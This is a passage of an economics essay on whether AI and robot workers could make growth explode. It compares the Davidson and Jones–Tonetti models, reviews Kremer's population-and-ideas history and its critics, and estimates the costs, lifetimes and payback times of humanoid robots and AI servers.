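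The low thresholds also depend on the Cobb–Douglas function, which Davidson and colleagues name as a simplifying assumption. Under it, adding AI workers who do 13% of the work can raise output without limit, even if people still do the other 87%. Increasing their number a thousandfold raises output by 82%, and increasing it a millionfold multiplies output by 3.3. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, even infinitely many AI workers would raise output by only 4%.

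Growth can take a long time to explode even if the threshold is low. Davidson and colleagues note that if the feedback is only slightly stronger than it needs to be, output may take many decades to run away. Their fast result assumes instead that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, which leaves out bottlenecks, output then becomes infinite within six years. Those trends are steep, with the world's stock of AI computing power doubling every seven months since 2022 and the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falling by about two thirds a year since 2012.

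### The same loop with weak links

Jones and Tonetti's model contains a similar loop but makes every task essential. Firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. New ideas raise machines' productivity much faster than people's, so firms gradually switch more tasks to machines. Research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. The returns to research come from the aggregate estimate, with λ = 1 and φ = −2.

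Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation. In the January 2026 version of their paper, which assumes an elasticity between tasks of 0.5, output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be if growth stayed constant. The March version uses an elasticity of 0.3 and lowers the gains to 3% and 13%. In Jones's slides from May, they are 4% and 15%.

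The model also has a measure, Φ, that plays the same role as the gain per trip around the loop, and growth explodes when it is above 1. Φ was 1.40 in the January version and 0.95 in the March version. At 1.40, output eventually becomes infinite, though a rough formula in the paper puts that 178 years away. At 0.95, growth climbs very slowly and levels off at 19% a year. Yet the two versions differ by only six percentage points in 2060, so whether an economy is above the threshold is a poor guide to its growth over the next few decades.

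Jones and Tonetti also try a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in Jones's later slides. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

The historical figures behind these results are uncertain, so better data could change the forecasts a good deal. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each sector and estimate which of them machines performed in each period. From the answers they calculate that, in American private business, machines' productivity at a task has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

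### Where the two papers part

In both papers, output funds research and research speeds up automation, and both use Bloom and colleagues' estimates. They differ mainly in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well an economy can make up for a shortage of the work that only people can do. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which now earns a third of income. With an elasticity of 1, output would have no limit. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 50% gain in output with an elasticity of 0.5, and the March version gives 18% with 0.3.

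The evidence favors an elasticity below 1 while people still do a substantial part of the work. Computers, for example, have become far more productive without a matching rise in total output. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter. The 13% threshold is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over 13% of tasks and then stopped.

But automation might not stop there, and the papers also differ on how fast it proceeds. Davidson and colleagues calculate what follows from a given amount of automation, while in Jones and Tonetti's main case, machines take over tasks at a pace based on the past 70 years. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result that growth explodes once machines perform every task, because the production function then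 becomes AK with improving technology.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) treats the timing of full automation as the main point of disagreement. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and it predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. From this it projects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of the recent progress in AI. Its reading of the model is sound, but its date for general-purpose robots extrapolates from trends in cognitive benchmarks to physical work, where evidence is thinner.

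Fast automation could also raise growth for a while even if some weak links remained. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people still had to do the rest, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output would rise about 3.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and twentyfold with one of 0.5. If that rise took 20 years, it would add between 6 and 15 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

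## The historical record of population, ideas and growth

The feedback loop between output and research may have operated before automation. For most of history, a larger harvest kept more children alive, so the number of people, and of potential inventors, grew with output. If the theory is right, growth should have accelerated while this held and stopped accelerating once families began having fewer children as they grew richer. The record roughly fits both predictions, although the early figures are poor and other explanations fit too.

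### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this loop. Take an economy that makes everything with labor and a fixed amount of land. If land earns a share f of output, then

Y = A · P^(1−f)

where P is the population and A is again the level of technology. Output per person is A/P^f, which falls as more people share the same land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when output per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people and not to richer ones, because population rises until output per person is back where it started. This ties the growth rate of population, g_P, to that of technology:

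g_P = g_A / f

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's share. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since everyone can use the same invention, a larger population improves its technology faster. In the simplest version the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, g_A = c·P, where c is research productivity per person. Putting this into the first equation gives

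g_P = (c/f) · P

When a population doubles, its percentage growth rate also doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, all the later ones together take another 1,000, so this is a Type II explosion. Most other theories don't predict this acceleration. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would also grow at a constant rate. Animals with a fixed food supply multiply more slowly as their numbers rise.

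The simple version sets both λ and φ to 1, and φ is probably lower. With the general ideas equation, population growth is proportional to P^(λ − f(1−φ)). It rises with population if

λ/(1−φ) > f

This is the condition for accelerating growth under automated research, with people in the place of machines and 1−f in the place of α.

### World population over a million years

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. For the years between 10,000 BC and 1900, he used the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For each of 37 periods, he compared the population at the start with its growth rate over the period. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the simple version of the model predicts.

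| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
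| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is good from 1500 to 1900 and much looser before that. Around 1000 BC, population grew about five times as fast as the line implies. The table also leaves out several periods without growth, including the two centuries after 1200, when the Mongol conquests and the Black Death killed much of the population of China and Europe.

Population explains 92% of the variation in growth rates across all periods, but this figure depends heavily on the last few centuries, when growth rates varied most. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure dropped to 62%, but the slope hardly changed. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

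Technology might also have accelerated by itself, with population following. Kremer calculates that this would require a φ of about 4, so that doubling the level of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

Comparing countries cannot test the model, because ideas cross borders. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer, and did not invent most of the technology it uses. A fair test has to compare regions that could not learn from each other.

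The end of the last ice age provided some. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. People in all of them lived by hunting and gathering. If population was initially proportional to land area, the larger regions should have developed faster. Kremer compared them around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact:

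| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were still hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

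Those odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out other causes as well. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals, and Eurasia seems to have started with more species that people could domesticate than Australia did. That could have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also underestimates population density in the Americas. When Kremer set its parameters to match the density of the Old World, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated figure.

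### How the loop broke

The simple version of Kremer's model assumes that population adjusts immediately to improvements in technology, but families can have only a limited number of children. When technology improves faster than population can respond, income per person rises, and at high incomes people tend to have fewer children. This shift from large families to small ones, called the demographic transition, has spread across the world since the end of the nineteenth century (Galor 2012, *Fertility and Growth*).

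Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, divide history into three stages. In the first, technology improves very slowly and population growth absorbs all the gains. In the second, income rises, but population growth rises with it. Output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820, and population growth absorbed two thirds of the increase in both periods. In the third stage, population growth falls and most of the gains raise income per person.

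Their explanation for the last step is schooling. When techniques stay the same for generations, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When techniques change quickly, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Faster technical progress also makes parents richer, which leads them to have more children, and this effect dominates at first. English data fit this pattern. Children born in the first years of the nineteenth century got 2.3 years of schooling on average, and those born around 1900 got 9.1. Births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

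*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001) models the same history, but in it fertility falls because people have become rich enough, not because technology is changing quickly. In both models, people stop being an input that accumulates as output grows, because more output now makes people richer and better educated but doesn't increase their number.

This can explain why growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating. Once population no longer responds to output, capital is the only ordinary input that still does, and the aggregate estimate of λ/(1−φ) is well below the 0.67 that acceleration would then require. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson looked at output and income in the United States, England and France and found clear acceleration in data starting in 1700 or 1800, but very little in data starting around 1900. Since about 1900, a growing population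 and a rising share of people in research have kept growth roughly steady.

Davidson thought the demographic transition was a more likely reason that growth stopped accelerating than ideas suddenly becoming much harder to find. In the models he examined, growth would have continued to accelerate through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, even with the diminishing returns to research that economists have measured. Once the demographic transition had happened, growth would have stopped accelerating even if those returns had been much better.

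### Doubts about the early figures

The most damaging objection to Kremer's first test is that nobody counted the world's population before modern times. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC probably all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating for millennia before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A single transition in those centuries fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration does.

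In Kremer's sources, whether population growth sped up or slowed after AD 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. In his main series, the population was 170 million in AD 1, and growth rose from 0.037% a year over the previous ten millennia to 0.061% over the next fifteen centuries. Another series in his appendix, by John Durand, has 300 million people in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. With those figures, and the same 4 million people in 10,000 BC, growth slowed from 0.043% to 0.035%.

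Agreement between data sets is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they can share sources. The historical economist Angus Maddison, whose output estimates many studies use, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that discarding them only means we know less about that period, which is not evidence against acceleration. The data since 1500 are better, and they show growth rising over several centuries, which is hard to reconcile with eras of constant growth separated by sudden jumps. This does not settle the matter, however, because Garfinkel's transition could have been slow.

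In the comments on Garfinkel's post, David Roodman, who fitted a growth curve to world output since 10,000 BC for Open Philanthropy, objects that Garfinkel tests too narrow a claim. Growth accelerates if the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, even if it rises less than proportionally. Roodman's estimate implies that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by a little under half. (In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for population until it became infinite on November 13, 2026, evidently as a joke.) But Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was.

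Garfinkel raises a second problem, which better population data would not solve. With parameters from recent research data, the model may not predict acceleration. The aggregate estimate of λ/(1−φ) is about 0.22 when technology multiplies the whole product, as it does here. That ratio is high enough for accelerating growth if land's share was a tenth, but if the share was a third, growth should have slowed. Kremer's calculation gives a ratio of 2, but it assumes that research effort grew only as fast as population, and in the twentieth century research effort grew much faster.

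In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the period since 1500 but somewhat too favorable for earlier periods.

### Britain, institutions and coal

Even with perfect data, Kremer's model would not explain why modern growth began in Britain. In 1800, China had 330 million people and all of Europe had 180 million. Kremer responds that his model describes the world over very long periods. Over shorter periods, he argues, differences in political and economic institutions can matter more than population, and low incomes may have made research less productive in populous countries. He also thinks research productivity plausibly rose around 1800. He finds no clear statistical break at that date in the full data, but can find one if the data end in 1960.

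Jones (2001) gives institutions a larger role. His quantitative analysis attributes the rise in living standards mainly to the loop between people and ideas and to better institutions for encouraging innovation, such as property rights. In Kremer's equations, better institutions would raise c, the research productivity of each person. They could therefore have sped up growth considerably without any change in population. If they did, the historical acceleration is weaker evidence of how strong the loop is.

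A rival account treats land as the main factor. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* summarizes a 2025 study of British data by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. If the economy had still depended on land as much as before, this growth would have made land scarcer and its rent much higher, but rents stayed nearly flat. The essay attributes this to coal and steam power replacing wood, animal power and the fields that supplied them.

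In Kremer's model, this amounts to a lower f. Suppose technology improves by 0.3% a year. If land's share is a third, population and output can both grow by 0.9% a year, and if the share drops to a tenth, they can grow by 3%. Population could hardly have grown that fast, so some of the gain would have raised incomes instead. Replacing a scarce input can thus make growth much faster even if new ideas arrive no faster.

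The two accounts are compatible, since a larger population may have invented the steam engine sooner, but they support different versions of the claim about AI. Kremer's loop is a precedent for growth that accelerates because machines do research, and coal is a precedent for the production-only version, in which investment gets around a shortage that had limited output. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares labor today to land in the past, but cautions that labor's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s and that labor has far more varied uses than farmland did.

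### Growth in steps

If growth rose in steps, it could still rise again. Robin Hanson makes this argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He divides human history into three eras of roughly steady growth:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

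If growth sped up by another factor of 60 to 250, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which doesn't match his own factors. He thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can do most mental work, because human time is the one input that has always been scarce.

This is much weaker evidence than Kremer's. It extrapolates from two transitions, one of which predates any records, and it includes no equation that would explain the size of a jump or predict its timing. Its doubling times also depend on the early estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. It does show that a history of steps is no reason to expect growth to stay at its current rate. Davidson argues that anyone confident that it will stay there has to explain why growth jumped before but cannot jump again.

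### AI workers in place of people

Davidson's main historical argument is that AI would undo the effect of the demographic transition. Before about 1880, extra output supported more people, who found more ideas. If robots could do every job more cheaply than people, the extra output would support more AI workers instead, and they would find the next ideas. Growth accelerated under the old feedback loop, so Davidson expects it to accelerate under the new one by default. In 2021, after allowing for bottlenecks and other objections, he put the chance that such robots would lead to explosive growth at more than one in three.

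The analogy is good on the point that matters most for the theory, whether output can be used to create more minds, but it is much less informative about speed. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, a doubling time of 34 years, and every new person needed years of care and schooling before starting work. Hanson expects companies to train a few machine workers intensively and then copy the best ones, so that a new worker is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it. The historical record has no example of an economy where firms could add workers that quickly, so we cannot learn from it how such an economy would behave or which shortages it would run into first.

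The number of AI workers would also depend on investment instead of fertility. In Kremer's model, nearly all additional output goes to feeding additional people, as if the economy had a very high savings rate. The owners of AI workers could consume the proceeds instead, which would slow growth. But while rising incomes gave parents reasons to have fewer children, they would give owners no similar reason to buy fewer AI workers, as long as each one earned more than it cost.

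AI workers might also contribute less to research than the same number of people, because copies of one system may be less varied and repeat more of each other's work. Kremer's estimates imply a λ of about 1 or more for human populations, but λ for copies could be well below that. Growth would probably still accelerate. If fixed inputs have a 5% share and φ is −2, growth accelerates as long as λ is above 0.15. But if λ is only slightly above 0.15, each round of the loop would add very little, and growth could take far longer to become explosive.

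## What robot and computer workers cost, how long they last and what they produce

Firms would decide how many machine workers to buy based on what each one costs and how much work it does. The purchase price is hard to compare with a wage because firms buy robots outright but pay people by the hour.

### The hourly cost of a machine worker

A firm can turn the price into a yearly cost:

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation) + energy and upkeep

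The interest rate is what the same money could earn elsewhere, so it counts even if the firm pays cash.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses $30,000 as the price of a mass-produced humanoid robot. If the robot works around the clock and draws 1 kW, its electricity costs $876 a year at $0.10 per kWh. If it also loses 25% of its value a year and the interest rate is 10%, depreciation and interest add $10,500, bringing the total to about $1.30 an hour. At an interest rate of 70%, the total is about $3.35 an hour. Neither total includes repairs or the computer that controls the robot.

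Fast growth could make an interest rate of 70% realistic. If new factories and robots returned 70% a year, nobody would lend to a robot buyer at 10%. In an economy that reinvests everything and grows at g*, the interest rate equals the growth rate. If people consume part of the output, growth is slower, but the return on new capital and the interest rate can stay just as high. Faster growth therefore makes machine labor more expensive, although $3.35 an hour is still far below an American wage.

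High interest rates raise the cost of durable things most. Raising the rate from 10% to 70% multiplies the yearly capital cost of this robot by 2.7, and that of a building that loses 3% of its value a year by 5.6. A very fast-growing economy would have a reason to build cheaper things that wear out sooner.

The table shows the cost of having a robot do as much work as a person does in an hour. This cost depends as much on how the robot performs as on its price.

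| Robot | At 10% interest | At 70% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, works around the clock at a person's pace | $1.30 | $3.35 |
| Same, but wears out in a year | $3.87 | $5.92 |
| Same, but costs $100,000 | $4.10 | $10.94 |
| Same, but works at a quarter of a person's pace | $5.19 | $13.41 |
| Same, but works only 2,000 hours a year | $5.35 | $14.35 |

### What humanoid robots sell for

The best evidence on prices comes from Unitree, a Chinese maker that had to disclose its sales when it went public in 2026. 陈 (2026), in *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*, reports from the prospectus that Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for 868 million yuan, or about $24,000 each. (Even makers' own documents disagree on some numbers. On its website, Unitree put its 2025 output above 6,500, while the prospectus gives 5,716.)

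These robots cost much less than that to make. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives a gross margin of 60% for the company's core businesses. If Unitree's humanoids earn the same margin as its robot dogs, one costs roughly $10,000 to make, before research and overhead. The company's margin has since narrowed, from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51% in the third, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026).

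Some models are cheaper still. The child-sized G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and the R1 at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. But these are prices for a body, and few buyers use it as a worker. Most of Unitree's direct customers for humanoids are technology companies, research institutes and universities. As of October 2026, its robots were still used mainly for shows and research, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026).

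A robot meant for industrial work may cost ten times as much. The American company Agility Robotics has orders for about 1,000 of its next model, worth more than $300 million in total, or about $300,000 each. The orders are conditional, and multi-year contracts like these may include services. The company's revenue in 2025 was only $1.8 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq*.

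Tesla has the most ambitious targets but has not yet sold any robots to outside customers. It is reportedly aiming to price its Optimus robot at $20,000. In August 2026 it was building several hundred a week, mostly for its own testing and data collection, and it eventually wants to build about 20,000 a week. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays these figures from The Information. In October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the first deliveries to other companies would come around the end of 2027.

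Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots the industry ships. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, about five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites counts from 19,100 to more than 30,000 for the same period. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who gives a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

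### How long they last and how much they do

We know much less about how long humanoids last than about what they cost. On Tesla's earnings call in October, Musk said that one problem the company still has to solve is making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) describes the hand as the main difficulty. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

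A $30,000 robot that lasted only a month would cost about $41 an hour, more than the American worker it is supposed to replace. If only the hands failed each month and a new pair cost $3,000, that would add about $4 an hour, three times the cost of everything else at 10% interest. The 25% depreciation in the example therefore assumes that makers will solve this durability problem, which they have not yet done.

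Nearly all figures on productivity come from makers too. The most favorable are for fixed, repetitive jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports the maker's claim that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics plant. At another plant, the G2 cut threads into seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker, so it could finish up to 40% more parts an hour.

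Robots have more difficulty handling soft materials. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, says its robot separates pieces of one type of fabric with a 97% success rate and would pay for itself in about 18 months. But its chief executive told the Hangzhou newspaper 钱江晚报 that the prototype was only 20–30% as efficient as a person, and the newspaper's reporter watched it take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了*, 2026).

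These claims are compatible if the robot is cheap and works long hours. A robot that works at a quarter of a person's pace for three shifts a day does three quarters of one worker's job. To pay for itself in 18 months, it can cost no more than about 13 months of that worker's pay, and less once energy and repairs are included.

Unfamiliar surroundings are even harder for robots. The American company Figure tested its robots on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% using a model that had not trained on the company's data on human behavior. That is fast progress, but a robot that fails at nearly half its tasks needs a person nearby. If one person paid $30 an hour can look after ten robots, supervision adds $3 an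 hour to the cost of each, which is more than the robot itself costs in the first example.

Binder argues that intelligence is the main thing robots lack. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. A machine with simple hands can therefore do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. This argument is persuasive about what robots could do, but much less so about how long they would last. Better control might put less strain on a robot's fingers, but the fingers and gears would still wear out.

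### What the computing costs

Every machine worker also needs a computer, which is all it needs for office work. Binder's example is a server with eight AI chips. It costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and performs up to 3 × 10^16 operations a second.

To convert the server's speed into a number of workers, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith considers 10^15 operations a second more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. The server could therefore do the work of 30 brains at once. A person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours and the server never stops, so it would replace about 130 workers. The hardware costs about $3,300 per worker replaced, which a $70,000 salary would cover in 17 days.

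The cost of an AI worker is proportional to the compute it needs, so it varies by a factor of 10,000 across Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The table applies the cost formula to this server, assuming 25% depreciation and 12 kW of power.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Workers replaced by one server | Cost per hour of work, 10% interest | Cost per hour of work, 70% interest |
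|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 13,000 | less than 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 10^15 | 130 | $0.61 | $1.58 |
| 10^16 | 13 | $6.06 | $15.80 |
| 10^17 | 1.3 | $61 | $158 |

At the middle estimate, a robot's computing costs less than its body. At the top of the range, AI workers would cost more than most human workers, and few firms would buy them until chips became much cheaper. The example also assumes that the server runs at its peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. At 40% of peak speed, the server would replace about 50 workers.

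Prices for finished work provide a check that does not rely on comparisons with the brain. Binder writes that on tasks AI can already do, such as transcription, routine translation and one-off scripts, it is typically far cheaper than the people it replaces. For a larger job, the bill can be compared with the working time it saves. For example, a hypothetical bill of $120,000 for AI agents to rewrite a large program could be compared with the year or two that ten engineers would have needed.

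The bill is then $6,000 to $12,000 for each year of an engineer's work. This is five to ten times what the middle row of the table implies at 10% interest, but a small fraction of an engineer's salary. It includes the AI company's profit but excludes the pay of the people who direct the agents. A rewrite also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Less well-defined work could cost much more, including the time people spend checking it.

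These prices are likely to fall. Binder points out that the cost of a given level of AI ability drops quickly, so an AI that at first costs as much as a human worker might soon cost a fraction of that.

### How long chips keep their value

Cloud companies and their critics disagree about how long an AI chip stays useful. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years, when two or three would be realistic. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

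Part of the disagreement comes from confusing wear with obsolescence. A chip wears out when it stops working, but it can become obsolete while it still runs as well as when it was new, because newer chips do the same work for less and so reduce what customers will pay for it.

Computer chips seem to wear out fairly slowly, even under very heavy use. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists what interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips. Faults in the chips and their memory caused about 220 interruptions. Even if each of these had destroyed a chip, the loss rate would be about 9% a year.

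Chips probably become obsolete faster than they break. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, a chip loses about 24% of its value a year even if it never breaks. It is worth 44% of its original price after three years and 19% after six. Writing it off evenly over six years would value it at 50% and zero at those points, so a six-year life is not an unreasonable assumption at this pace. Burry would be right if prices halved every year instead, because the chip would then be worth only 13% of its original price after three years.

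An obsolete chip can still be worth running. At the prices behind Binder's example, a server earns about $140,000 a year in rent and uses about $10,500 of electricity. Rents could halve three times and still cover the electricity. Owners short of power or space might replace the server sooner, because a new one would do more work with the same amount of either.

The dispute over how long servers last matters less for the cost of machine labor than for shareholders. At 10% interest and Carlsmith's middle estimate, an hour of AI work costs $0.47 if the server lasts six years and $0.74 if it lasts three. If technology stands still in a growth model, capital wears out but doesn't become obsolete. A model that combines fixed technology with today's depreciation rates for computers, which include obsolescence, therefore underestimates growth.

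### Six weeks, five months or two years

Binder's $30,000 robot does work that a person would charge $30 an hour for. If it works around the clock, it earns about $263,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot under expert AI control would work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume the robot costs $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. The two estimates differ almost entirely in the price of the robot.

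Davidson and Hadshar do not think the number of robots could double in five months. The price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will make robots for years. An economy that doubles its robots in a year has to pay for a second factory within that year. Suppose the factory accounts for a tenth of the $100,000 price and lasts ten years. Paying for the new factory within one payback time would then raise that time from five months to about ten.

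Building quickly also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling in five months would require building new ones within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that these two problems lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower their estimate to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price today.

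Both payback calculations value the robot's work at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. The work of the first robots would be worth that much, but wages might fall by the time there were a million. Suppose robots increased the supply of labor tenfold while the amount of other equipment stayed the same. If labor started with two thirds of income, a wage of $30 an hour would fall to about $14 in a Cobb–Douglas economy, and to less than $2 if the elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment were 0.5.

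Investors would keep adding robots until an hour of robot labor earned only what it cost. At that point the $30,000 robot would take almost three years to earn back its price at 10% interest, or about a year at 70%. A payback time of six weeks therefore measures the incentive to build the first robots, but not how fast an economy full of them would grow.

A robot also needs capital to work with. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the average American worker uses about $390,000 of capital and produces about $111,000 a year. A $30,000 robot would be only 7% of the cost of adding a fully equipped worker. The robot and its equipment would take 3.8 years to produce output equal in value to their cost if the equipment ran for as many hours as it does now, or about ten months if all of it could run for 8,760 hours a year instead of 2,000. Both figures are approximate, because many plants already run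 more than one shift and some of this capital is housing. A free robot would shorten these times by only 7%, so the price of robots has little effect on growth once they are this cheap.

Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to a similar calculation for factories. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the capital took about two years to produce its own value. They expect round-the-clock operation and better management to cut this to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the mines, power plants and roads that factories depend on, but input–output tables include them.

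### How fast robots could get cheaper

Makers usually get better at producing something as they produce more of it. A learning curve describes this as the number of times that total production has to double before the cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates for industries that resemble robotics:

| Industry | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling |
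|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

The estimate for robots is the least reliable, because ARK Invest, an investment firm, did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar also list 3 doublings for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips. Those two figures come from Bloom and colleagues and refer to doublings of research effort, not production, so they are not directly comparable with the other estimates.

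Unitree's sales allow a rough check of how quickly robot prices fall as production grows. In 2023 it sold 5 humanoids at nearly 600,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. By the end of 2025 it had sold 5,632 in total, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and the average price had fallen to 166,000 yuan. Total sales therefore doubled about ten times while the price fell by slightly less than three quarters, or about five and a half doublings for each halving of the price. Much of the reduction came from selling smaller robots, so this is not a clean learning curve. Prices also include profit, which can change while costs stay the same.

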